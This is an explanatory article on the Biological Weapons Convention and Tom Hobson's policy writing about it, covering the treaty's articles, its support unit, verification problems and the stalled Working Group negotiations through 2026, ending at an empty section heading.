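# Tom Hobson on the Biological Weapons Convention

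## What is the Biological Weapons Convention, and what has Tom Hobson written about it?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the treaty that bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975, and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. Some writers call it the BTWC, for Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. Tom Hobson is a researcher in Cambridge who works on biosecurity and emerging technology. Since 2021, he and various colleagues have written a handful of short texts that discuss or mention the treaty, most of them addressed to the British government or about what Britain should do. Britain helped create the BWC, and the treaty's members were trying to repair it when these texts were written.

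### Origins and membership

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which predates the BWC, prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but many governments joined it on condition that they could retaliate in kind. Klein, Hobson and Sundaram (2023) note in *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* that it therefore amounted to a ban on first use. It also did not stop anyone from making and keeping the weapons.

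After the Second World War, diplomats tended to negotiate about chemical and biological weapons together. Chemical weapons were the harder problem because armies had used them on a large scale, and by the 1960s American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1968 Britain, drawing on research inside its foreign ministry, became the first country to propose a separate agreement on biological weapons. The proposal led to a draft treaty and, after a few years of talks, to the BWC. There was no comparable treaty for chemical weapons until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which, unlike the BWC, provided for inspectors.

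Sources differ slightly on how many states now belong to the treaty. Its small staff in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), prepared the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) as a background paper for a UN conference. It lists Comoros as the 188th state party, in February 2025, and Kiribati as the 189th, in May. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), names the same two new members but gives a total of 190. That looks like a miscount, because China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also gives 189, as of December 2025, in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the treaty, and Israel has done neither.

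### What the articles require

In Article I, the central ban, each state party undertakes never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also covers weapons and equipment for delivering such agents or toxins. Whether a holding is legal depends on its purpose, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion, and the BWC has no list of forbidden germs. The type and quantity of material are evidence of that purpose. For example, a clinic may keep botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, and a defence laboratory may keep a little to test an antidote, but a government that produces it in bulk for no medical use breaks the treaty.

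This wording has kept the ban from going out of date. An organism assembled from synthetic DNA falls under Article I if someone makes it for a hostile purpose, even if nobody had imagined such an organism in 1972. The drawback is that outsiders have to judge intent, and much of the knowledge and equipment in biology is dual use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar criterion, but it also lists specific chemicals in schedules, so its inspectors have something definite to look for.

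Article I does not ban research, so a state may lawfully study a dangerous pathogen until the work becomes weapons development. Article I does not explicitly ban use either, but the ISU says the Convention "effectively prohibits" it, because a state would have to possess a weapon to use it, and possession is banned.

Articles II and III require states to destroy existing weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, and forbid them to help anyone else acquire such weapons. Article IV requires every state party to take whatever measures it needs to prohibit and prevent the same activities at home, including those of companies, universities and private persons. Britain, for instance, passed a Biological Weapons Act in 1974. The wording gives governments considerable discretion, and they have implemented it in different ways. Klein and colleagues recount that at a meeting of experts in 2018,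 Britain presented its new national Biological Security Strategy as a model of how to turn the treaty's purpose into coordinated policy. Hobson's writing relates to the BWC most often through Article IV, because so much of it concerns that strategy and its successor.

A state party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V, either with that government alone or in a wider meeting. Under Article VI, it can also complain to the UN Security Council and request an investigation, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The Council's five permanent members all belong to the BWC, and any of them can veto an investigation. Neither article provides for routine inspections.

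Article VII promises assistance to a state party if the Security Council decides that a violation has exposed it to danger. This promise was rather theoretical for a long time. Klein and colleagues write that the COVID-19 pandemic has made it more urgent to work out how to carry it out, since a country would need much of the same help after a biological attack as in any severe outbreak.

Article X requires states parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology, and gives them the right to take part in it. They must also apply the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. For many poorer members, this cooperation is the main practical benefit of joining. It is less clear how much the article requires of richer members. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of cooperation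 and assistance under the treaty, each state party decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance, because no protocol or institution exists to settle the question.

Article XII called for a single conference, five years after the treaty took effect, to examine how it was working and to take new science into account. States parties have since held a review conference about every five years, with a programme of shorter meetings in between. The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva in November and December 2022 and set up a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the BWC. The tenth must take place no later than 2027.

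### The Implementation Support Unit

The treaty had no permanent support unit for its first three decades, until states parties created the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) at the Sixth Review Conference in 2006. The ISU is based in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, but the states parties fund it entirely. Its staff organise the treaty's meetings, encourage more countries to join, help members implement the treaty and run a database of requests for and offers of assistance. They also handle the confidence-building measures (CBMs), the yearly returns in which states report on relevant laboratories and activities.

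The Ninth Review Conference raised the size of the Unit from three people to four. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers and an intern who served at that December's meeting, so at least one post probably depends on money from outside the regular allocation. The Unit does seek such money, and UNODA, the disarmament office that hosts it, describes an approach to donors for longer-term work with African states. The Unit's present mandate runs only until 2027, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on the treaty's meetings. If states parties failed to renew the mandate, the BWC would lose its staff.

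The Chemical Weapons Convention is run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has several hundred employees. In November 2025 its member states approved spending of about EUR 82.9 million for 2026, including about EUR 33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The plan includes 210 inspections under the convention's article on peaceful chemical activities, rising to 241 in 2027. The ISU's four or five salaries in a shared UN office can only come to a small fraction of the OPCW's budget. The comparison gives an idea of how much would have to be built if states ever decided to check compliance with the BWC as they do with the chemical treaty. It does not prove that the ISU is underfunded for its present tasks, which do not include inspections.

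### Hobson's background

Hobson came to biological weapons from the study of military technology. In an interview on his Centre for the Study of Existential Risk staff profile, *Tom Hobson, Research Associate*, he says he studied the history and politics of Central and Eastern Europe at Glasgow, spent some unhappy months in corporate sales, taught English and did charity work, and then took a part-time master's in global security. His doctorate at the University of Bath examined the technology programmes of the US Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort in the 2010s to keep a military lead over rivals through new technology. He asked how people in the US defence department come to share a picture of future war, and how that picture influences which technologies they pursue.

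The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies threats of human extinction. An undated CSER staff page lists Hobson as a Research Associate who also contributes to BioRISC, a biosecurity initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge. His research at CSER has included how military and defence planners think about the uses of biology. He is sceptical of the usual talk about "disruptive technologies", and worries more that advanced technology will reproduce the inequality and environmental damage of the societies that make it.

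### The documents

The earliest text is *Submission of evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee Inquiry on Tech* (Hobson and Edwards, 2022), which Hobson submitted to the House of Commons committee in 2021 with Brett Edwards, a lecturer in security and public policy at Bath. CSER put it on its website in April 2022. Hobson and Edwards argue that Britain should track new technologies and the emerging rules for them more systematically, and should have one institution to coordinate the work. They write about technology assessment in general and its place in foreign policy, and the BWC is at most one application of it.

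In March 2022, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to biology, proposing a national coordinating body in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy*. The Cabinet Office had asked for evidence on a new strategy. Hobson led the submission, and ten co-authors contributed equally, among them Edwards, Lalitha Sundaram of CSER and Malcolm Dando, an emeritus professor of international security at Bradford. Four of the ten held posts in zoology or conservation biology, which may help explain why the text presents weapons as one biological danger among several, alongside natural disease and environmental decline. The passages on the BWC concern Britain's part in negotiating and developing the treaty, how its members review new science, and the education of scientists about their obligations.

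London Metropolitan University's repository lists the evidence by Hobson and colleagues as a working paper. It was a response to the government's call, which received 118 responses, 46 per cent of them from academia, according to *UK biological security strategy*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

In February 2023, Hobson and Sundaram produced an infographic, *Trends & Governance in Bio Risk*, for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). His fullest treatment of the BWC is a report he wrote with Sundaram and Alexandra Klein, a research assistant at CSER, on a workshop about the Ninth Review Conference and what Britain should do next. CSER published it on 20 June 2023, eight days after the government had released the new strategy that the report still describes as forthcoming.

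Hobson also co-wrote a reply to that strategy, *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, led by Sophie Rose at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The reply is about British policy, and in it Rose, Nelson and colleagues welcome the government's promise of clearer leadership and accountability on biosecurity. Hobson appears to have published nothing on the BWC as sole author, and nothing devoted to it since 2023. The workshop report and the two submissions of evidence are not journal articles, though three named readers reviewed the report before publication.

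### Who was at the 2023 workshop

The workshop took place at the University of Cambridge in April 2023. Klein and colleagues say 19 experts attended, though their list of participants has 18 names, including their own. Most of the others were at universities, from doctoral students to Christopher Chyba, a professor at Princeton. Some came from organisations that follow or support arms control, such as VERTIC, a London body that works on treaty verification and implementation, and CBW Events, whose editor, Richard Guthrie, attended. Isabel Webb, head of technology strategy at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was the only serving British official, going by the posts listed. John Walker had previously run the Foreign Office's research unit on arms control and disarmament.

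The list includes no diplomats from other countries and nobody from a biotechnology company. When participants discussed why governments disagree in Geneva, or why industry takes so little part in the BWC, they were mostly describing the conduct of others. Their views still deserve attention because many of them knew the subject very well, but they had broadly similar jobs in two allied countries.

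Klein and colleagues present the report as a summary of themes and discussions, so it cannot be taken as a statement of Hobson's own opinions. They attribute many points to unnamed "participants" or "attendees", and a reader cannot tell who held a given view or how many agreed. The participants did not always agree. They debated at length whether a national biosecurity strategy should assign detailed tasks or only set out broad principles, and the question is left open in the report. Other sentences have no attribution. The funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, disclaims the opinions in the report and assigns them to its authors, which makes those sentences the joint view of Klein, Hobson and Sundaram. Klein is named first in the opening credits, and Hobson is named first in the suggested citation.

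## Why can the treaty not check whether states comply?

The BWC has no inspectors or compulsory declarations, and its members have never agreed on how to judge whether one of them is breaking it. The lack of such procedures, known as verification, mattered in the case of the Soviet Union, which helped found the treaty and then, as a member, built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme was inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments suspected this for years but had no way under the treaty to check, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

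### Why biological work is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on accounting. They measure the uranium or plutonium at a site, compare it with the operator's records and ask about any difference. This method does not work for living organisms because they reproduce and die, as delegates pointed out in the talks covered by CBW Events' *Fifth Session, fourth day* (2024). Limits on quantity have a similar problem. Revill's *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024) quotes a 1999 warning from negotiators that a stock of microbes could outgrow any permitted amount "within a matter of hours". A state could keep a few legal vials in a freezer during an inspection and grow a large batch after the inspectors left.

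Equipment is weak evidence of a violation too, because a weapons maker needs the same kinds of vessels and dryers that produce vaccines, antibiotics and food enzymes. The ban depends on purpose, so an inspector who finds this equipment still has to work out what it is for. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that for this reason some experts on the treaty increasingly think true verification may be impossible.

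Inspectors would also have a great deal of biology to look at. Revill counts some 17,000 institutions that published papers on biology in 2022 alone. Zakaria and Naik (2025) write in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* that inspectors could not safely look only at the few laboratories with the highest level of containment, because a weapon could come from a less secure laboratory or from several small ones working together.

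Inspections have worked before. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, than its hospitals could use. This evidence helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had run a biological weapons programme. But those inspectors had sweeping powers that the Security Council imposed after Iraq lost the Gulf War, and no government is likely to grant such powers voluntarily.

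### What a form and an inspection would show at a vaccine plant

Suppose a state party has a factory that makes a vaccine from killed bacteria. Workers grow the live, dangerous organism in large vessels, kill it with heat or chemicals, purify what is left and fill vials with it. Up to the killing step, their work is much the same as it would be in a weapons plant.

The government declares the factory in its yearly CBM return. On the form for vaccine plants, it gives the factory's name, address and a general description of the diseases its vaccines prevent. Officials in other countries can then compare the entry with trade figures, scientific papers and satellite pictures. But they do not learn how big the vessels are or how much the workers grow in them, and nobody visits to check the entry.

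Inspectors could find out much more by measuring the vessels, reading the batch records, interviewing staff, taking samples and checking whether output matches the number of doses sold. If the vessels could make fifty times as much vaccine as the country uses, inspectors would ask the managers why, but the reason might be innocent, such as a reserve for pandemics. A clean result would hold only for the day of the visit, because staff routinely sterilise the equipment between batches and could grow something else in it a month later. The company would also have shown outsiders its strains and methods, which may be its most valuable property.

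An inspection could expose an inconsistency and make cheating harder, but it could not confirm what the owner intended. A routine visit to a declared plant would not reveal another plant that the government had hidden. To find a hidden plant, inspectors would need the right to make a short-notice visit to a site that another state had named.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

At their 1991 review conference, states parties appointed a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, from satellite surveillance to interviews and on-site sampling. It found that some of them, especially in combination, could increase confidence that states were complying, but that none would be enough alone. Zakaria and Naik consider many of the 21 redundant,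 pointing out that interviewing, monitoring and examining laboratory staff are listed separately. They also say that the full set of measures would be intrusive.

Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had circulated a complete compromise text. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, accept a limited number of visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. A new international organisation would have run the system.

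The United States rejected the text that July. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the protocol would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. The United States also believed that the protocol would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk, and that further drafting could not fix it. Revill recalls that parts of the pharmaceutical industry were also critical because they feared the effects of intrusive inspections.

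Supporters of the protocol, including Britain and other European states, did not expect visits to catch every cheat. They argued that a government with something to hide would have to lie on more forms and take more risks, and that states would at last have an agreed way to investigate a serious suspicion.

The United States is right about what a visit to a vaccine plant can prove, but its objection sets a standard that other arms control treaties do not meet. Matthew Shearer, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, makes this point in *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024), a collection of four experts' views. He agrees that there is too much biology in the world to assess all of it, but says that neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires such completeness.

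The protocol might have failed even with American support, because the text needed every state's consent and several states still wanted to use it to loosen Western export controls. According to Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a few states nevertheless blame the treaty's weakness mainly or entirely on the July 2001 decision. Formal discussion of verification stopped for two decades.

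### Confidence-building measures

That left states parties with the CBMs, which they had adopted in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts drew up the forms in 1987, and the 1991 review conference expanded them into roughly their present shape. A government now reports on its high-containment laboratories, its biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant scientific publications, its laws, any past offensive programme and its vaccine plants. In 2011 states dropped a form on contacts between scientists, and they have changed little of substance since.

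In 2023, 104 states filed a return, the first time the number had passed 100, according to *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024). Only 31 of them made their returns public. Before 2021, no more than half the member states had filed in any year.

The researchers interviewed 53 experts about the reasons, 38 of them from national delegations. Some interviewees thought states had a duty to file because the 1986 conference had called the measures "politically binding", while others considered them wholly voluntary. The first return takes a lot of work because officials have to find out which ministries, companies and universities hold the information. Several delegations said that after that they mostly update the previous year's version. Some governments find the exercise useful because they learn what laboratories they have.

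The criticisms of accuracy and analysis are connected, because nobody has the job of checking whether a return is complete or correct. The ISU collects and distributes the returns but has no formal role in comparing or summarising them, and it is unclear how much governments read one another's. Interviewees described a circle in which states that see little value in the returns do not file, which leaves the others with even less to compare. Independent researchers could do some of the analysis, but they can see fewer than a third of the documents.

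### Accusing another state

Before 2022, states had held only one formal consultative meeting under Article V. They met in 1997 after Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop pests from an aircraft, but the meeting did not settle the matter.

Russia has since used both Article V and Article VI, the route to the Security Council. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it alleged that the United States was financing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories worked on human and animal health, and that the American money came from a programme to reduce dangers left over from the Soviet period. That March, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

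At Russia's request, states parties held a consultative meeting in Geneva in August and September 2022. Russia presented documents and questions, and the United States and Ukraine answered them. The participants could not agree on whether the answers were adequate, so the meeting ended without a finding. Russia then lodged the first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to create a commission of inquiry. The proposal needed nine votes in November but got only two, from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

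Most Western analysts treat the charge as propaganda, and Fluegel describes it as part of a years-long disinformation campaign. But the procedures did not establish that. No independent team visited a laboratory or examined the documents at either stage, and because of the veto, a well-founded accusation could have ended the same way. CBW Events reports that at the December 2024 talks, at least one delegation called it unacceptable that some states can shield themselves from investigation through the Council.

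### The Secretary-General's mechanism

Any member state can bypass the Council by asking the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, under an arrangement that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1987. The Secretary-General can then send a team drawn from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, but the team needs the host government's permission to enter. The UN used this mechanism to investigate alleged chemical attacks in Syria in 2013, but has never used it to investigate a biological attack. The mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so it would not have applied to Russia's central claim, which was about what laboratories were developing.

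In the report of Hobson's 2023 workshop, Klein and colleagues write that Britain has done substantial work on "closing the compliance gap", which they suggest might be viewed as a hallmark of its approach to the BWC. Their main example is that Britain leads a group of states that wants to strengthen investigations under the mechanism. Better investigations would help after a suspected attack, and might deter one, but they would not show what a vaccine plant was doing in peacetime.

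Klein and colleagues otherwise mention verification only briefly. They list cooperation on compliance and verification among the challenges that "remain prominent", and write that the invasion of Ukraine and rising international tension have made agreement harder in several forums, including the BWC. They do not propose a verification system or say whether one should be legally binding.

In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries called on the UN Secretary-General to review the mechanism, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

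### New methods and the doubts about them

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when states created the Working Group. Revill, who worked on weapons of mass destruction at the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that some technical obstacles have shrunk since 2001. Analysts can now learn a good deal from open sources, such as commercial satellite pictures and public databases. Microbial forensics, which uses the genetic and chemical traces in a sample to help identify its source, has also improved. Revill suggests that states convene a successor to VEREX to evaluate such techniques and that willing governments run trial inspections, as negotiators did before the Chemical Weapons Convention.

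The case is modest, since Revill also says that no affordable and acceptable system could guarantee to detect every biological weapon. The cost would still be large compared with the BWC's entire budget, which was $2.1 million for 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency had set aside over $166 million for nuclear verification the year before. Better forensics also help most once there is an outbreak or a sample to study, and are less useful for finding a programme that has not yet released anything.

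Zakaria and Naik, writing for the International Science Council, propose rating each state's compliance on a five-step scale from full to incomplete, rather than as yes or no. A designated BWC body would base the rating on CBM returns, reports that states already make to the World Health Organization and the UN, and open-source information. Countries that scored badly because they lacked money or trained people would get help. Inspectors would use more intrusive methods, such as portable DNA sequencers, only where the other evidence justified them.

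The scheme would probably give states better information about one another, but it is less clear that it would find weapons. The top grade goes to a state that reports fully and has good safeguards, and a government with a secret programme could manage both. Zakaria and Naik accept that their scale cannot establish a violation, which they think requires an investigation. Shearer distinguishes verification, which means confirming that a state has carried out its obligations, such as passing the necessary laws, from deciding whether a particular activity is permitted or prohibited. Most of the scale measures the former. The scheme also faces a political difficulty, because a state that failed to report for several years could face restrictions on the cooperation funding that poorer members value.

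The most unexpected proposal came from US President Donald Trump. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, he announced an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to SIPRI, American diplomats later invited other countries to join.

The fullest account of what followed is *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. The American government published no plan and submitted no working paper to the December session in Geneva. Instead, it held a lunchtime event on 15 December, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed ways AI might help with the treaty, such as helping governments fill in their CBM forms, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. DiNanno spoke about verification only at the end and did not connect it with AI. The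 speakers avoided questions from a non-governmental organisation about how anyone would test such a system or keep confidence in it.

Fluegel had argued earlier that month that diplomats were paying too much attention to the technology. AI would not solve the verification problem by itself, Fluegel thought, but a president's interest was valuable after decades of American reluctance, and Russia had called the idea "brilliant". That hope was reasonable at the time, but Fluegel already warned that the lack of any follow-up was putting it at risk. Software can search far more records than a human analyst. The technical doubt is more basic, because someone still has to decide what counts as suspicious, and Shearer observes that there is no typical biological weapons programme to use as a model.

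### A binding system or a looser one

An older argument about law underlies the argument over methods. Littlewood and Lentzos report that China, Iran and Russia want a single legally binding agreement negotiated by all the members. Russia has revived its proposals for lists of pathogens and quantitative checks on material, but Littlewood and Lentzos say flatly that these will not work under a ban based on purpose. Anastasia Malygina, a Russian scholar and one of the four experts in the collection by Lele and colleagues, makes the more general case for binding rules. Malygina argues that voluntary declarations provide only transparency, whereas verification requires mandatory, consistent reporting and an impartial authority to check it.

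Britain, the United States and the European Union oppose treating a single binding instrument as the only way forward, though they do not reject every binding measure. The EU and the United States have suggested turning parts of the confidence-building measures into compulsory declarations. In November 2024 the United States, Britain and five other countries outlined a possible BWC organisation that would visit maximum-containment laboratories to become familiar with them. Many other governments, including Panama, Malawi and Singapore, have been willing to consider any measure before deciding on its legal form.

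Littlewood defends flexibility because states differ. A country that has never had a weapons programme does not need the same scrutiny as one accused of an attack, so verification need not be the same for every state and could even be carried out nationally or regionally. But a government scrutinised more closely by its rivals would be unlikely to accept the result as neutral. In August 2026 India asked for wording that would apply any verification arrangements to all states parties equally and without discrimination.

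CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports a clear consensus among delegations in February that the next review conference should set up a new group on compliance and verification, open to all members. The delegations disagreed about what the group should cover. The United States wanted to concentrate on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy weapons, while others wanted to include more of the treaty, in some cases the promises of cooperation in Article X.

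In August, less than a year after Trump's speech, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of that session, delegations had provisionally agreed on almost all of the list of topics the new group might discuss, through a compromise using language from Article I. They also agreed on a text about CBMs that balances proposals to change the forms with proposals for voluntary measures. None of this commits anyone until the members adopt the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that five negotiating days remained to finish it, in a session due to open on 7 December.

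## Why do the treaty's conferences agree on so little?

States parties make their joint decisions by consensus, so any one of the treaty's 189 members can block a text by objecting to it. Klein and colleagues see this as the main structural obstacle to improving the BWC. Their chief example is the Ninth Review Conference, which ended four months before their workshop.

### The Ninth Review Conference

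The conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Even choosing a president had been difficult. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, was due to preside, but according to SIPRI there was no clear nomination. The job went to Leonardo Bencini, an Italian ambassador. The movement and its partners kept their right to preside over the tenth conference, according to the preparatory committee's report, reprinted by the Indian defence institute IDSA (2022).

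Mackby and Katakam (2023) explain in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* that a review conference's final document normally has three parts: a record of the meeting, a declaration in which states reaffirm the treaty and review it article by article, and decisions about future work. The day before the conference closed, the draft declaration was 14 pages long. Bencini negotiated behind closed doors until the early hours of 16 December and then announced that there was no consensus on the draft. Several points were still in dispute, including a passage Russia wanted about laboratories in Ukraine, and the members dropped the whole declaration.

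They did agree on a shorter list of decisions. These renewed the ISU's mandate, gave it a fourth post and created the Working Group, which could meet for 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026. The Group had seven topics:

- cooperation under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance under Article VII
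- organisation and finance

Delegates applauded when they adopted the document. Russia's representative then blamed an unnamed country for the loss of the declaration, the American representative answered, and the American delegation walked out.

Klein and colleagues describe the ISU's renewal and the continued programme of meetings as the "bare minimum" for keeping the treaty in operation. They call the Working Group the most important result, but say it was unclear how the Group would make progress on subjects on which the conference had just failed to agree.

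### Deletion and deferral

Klein and colleagues argue that the need for consensus leads to two main outcomes. In "consensus by deletion", delegates cut from the published text whatever they cannot agree on. The record then misleads readers, since subjects are often missing precisely because they are important and divisive. In "consensus by deferral", delegates pass the problem to a later meeting. Klein and colleagues find this less obviously harmful, but say it produces little action and loads later meetings, especially the Working Group's, with agendas they cannot complete.

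Besides the declaration, delegates in 2022 deleted a passage encouraging states to use the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct that China had initiated with American support. They also cut proposals to get more states to file CBM returns and advice on managing risks in laboratories. Some governments insisted on removing every reference to COVID-19, although, as Mackby and Katakam note, the pandemic was a large part of why most members wanted a more active treaty.

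Deletion does not completely hide a dispute, because the draft of 15 December still exists and observers reported the arguments over it. The greater loss is agreed wording, which later negotiators build on. According to CBW Events, for example, delegates in August 2026 agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers only after rewriting it to recall what earlier review conferences had said. The 2022 conference left no article-by-article review, so they had to go back to wording from 2016 or earlier.

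The clearest case of deferral is that of two proposed bodies, which delegates call mechanisms. One would promote cooperation under Article X, as developing countries had long asked, and the other would advise members on new science, which Iran had long opposed. The draft of 15 December would have allowed work in both to start at once. But the final text committed states only to develop each mechanism "with a view to establishing" it, after the Working Group had made recommendations. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes how more and more detail was also deleted from the science proposal in successive drafts during the last week.

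Deferring a decision can work when the task is small. The 2016 review conference failed to agree on a programme of work and left the matter to the following year's Meeting of States Parties, which adopted one. The Working Group had a much larger task than agreeing on a programme of work.

### The package that failed in December 2024

The Group had 60 days for substantive discussion over four years, and the review conference had encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. By late 2024 the two mechanisms had broad support, SIPRI reported in its yearbook chapter *Biological weapons and security threats*. The Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, proposed that states adopt both in 2025 at a Special Conference, an extra meeting of the members. Otherwise they would have to wait for the review conference in 2027.

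Russia stopped the negotiations on the evening of 12 December 2024, the day before the session ended. The talks were private, and CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024) only outlines them. The argument was about paragraph 16 of the decisions that created the Group, which is reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Under that paragraph, the Group adopts a report by consensus "at the completion of its work" and submits it to the Tenth Review Conference or an earlier Special Conference. Russia took this to cover the mechanisms as well. In Meyer's account, this meant the Group would have to finish every item on its agenda before states could adopt either mechanism.

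The wording partly supports Russia, since paragraph 16 mentions a single report at the end. But in the separate paragraphs on the mechanisms, states asked only for "appropriate recommendations" and set no date. Bencini, who had presided when states agreed the text, rejected Russia's interpretation, and 39 states, most of them European, set out their own in a working paper. Other delegations wanted to know why Russia had not raised the point earlier, and none of Russia's usual allies supported it in public.

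In an angry speech the next morning, Meyer warned that the mechanisms would at best "be born old" if they had to wait. The session closed without adopting even a procedural report.

Iran had openly taken a similar position two days before Russia objected, telling the Group that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events considers Iran's position substantive and Russia's a use of procedure to prevent discussion. Either position would have affected the mechanisms in much the same way.

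This episode supports Klein and colleagues' warning about deferral, though an overloaded agenda was only part of the problem. Delegates had found time to bring the mechanisms close to agreement. But the review conference had assigned the mechanisms to the same group as verification and other decades-old disputes, so a government could insist that the nearly finished work wait until the other issues were agreed.

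### Three empty annual meetings

The yearly Meetings of States Parties have done even less. Russia objected at the 2023, 2024 and 2025 meetings to the terms on which observers take part. It says observers should not criticise member states in official proceedings, and has complained about comments by NATO and the European Union. Without agreed rules of procedure, the meetings could not discuss anything of substance.

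In 2024 no regional group would nominate a chair until the day of the meeting, which then lasted about 25 minutes of the 18 hours available. The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) set aside three days for the following year's meeting to cover statements, the budget, the ISU's annual report and an update on the Working Group, but that meeting closed on its first day. About a dozen delegations spoke about the dispute, and none explicitly supported Russia.

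### Negotiating the text

Meyer stayed on as chair and moved the Group from general discussion to drafting. He circulated a text in July 2025, and in December delegates began going through a 29-page version paragraph by paragraph. They covered about a page and a half on the third day. When the session ended on 12 December, they had just reached page 21 and agreed on roughly half of the text.

Minor disputes over wording caused some of the delay. Russia wanted the text to say explicitly that certain activities were voluntary, while western European delegations thought it was enough that states were only "encouraged" to do them. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation, and CBW Events could not tell whether Russia wanted a better text or was deliberately using up time. Iran kept proposing amendments that nobody else supported.

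Meyer had already told delegates that consensus was "not a veto", and on Canada's suggestion he began to reject amendments that had only one supporter. He also cut some paragraphs on which delegates could not agree, which CBW Events called "consensus by deletion". Guthrie says he had used the phrase before, and Klein and colleagues may have taken it from him, since he attended their workshop. The deletions were a deliberate way to save time as well as a result of deadlock, but they frustrated delegations whose proposals disappeared.

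Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN had warned that failure in December 2025 would probably delay any new measures until 2028 at the earliest. The Group took a week from its planned August session to add one in February 2026. By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on about 75 per cent of the text, formally or informally, and by the end of August the figure was 93.5 per cent.

Those percentages overstate how close the Group came to success, because they are based on word counts and the hardest subjects came last. On the first day in August, some delegations refused to accept wording in the formal meeting that they had approved in private. Meyer postponed discussion of the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting. He also postponed discussion of economic sanctions, then passed the subject to a small group. Some developing countries argue that sanctions and refusals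 of export licences violate Article X, while exporting countries insist on their right to block a sale that might help someone make a weapon.

Like Russia and Iran, the United States hindered agreement. It had supported the Tianjin guidelines in 2022, but in December 2025 it refused to endorse them unless other guidelines were mentioned too, and in August it proposed deleting the sentence about them. In August it was also the only country to oppose compromise wording on regional and gender balance among scientific experts. It objected to letting a new cooperation fund accept money from donors that are not states parties, such as the EU. The Netherlands replied that it would probably not contribute if the EU could not. These disputes were over particular paragraphs, however, and CBW Events judged in February that the great majority of delegations supported the package as a whole.

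### Staff, money and politics

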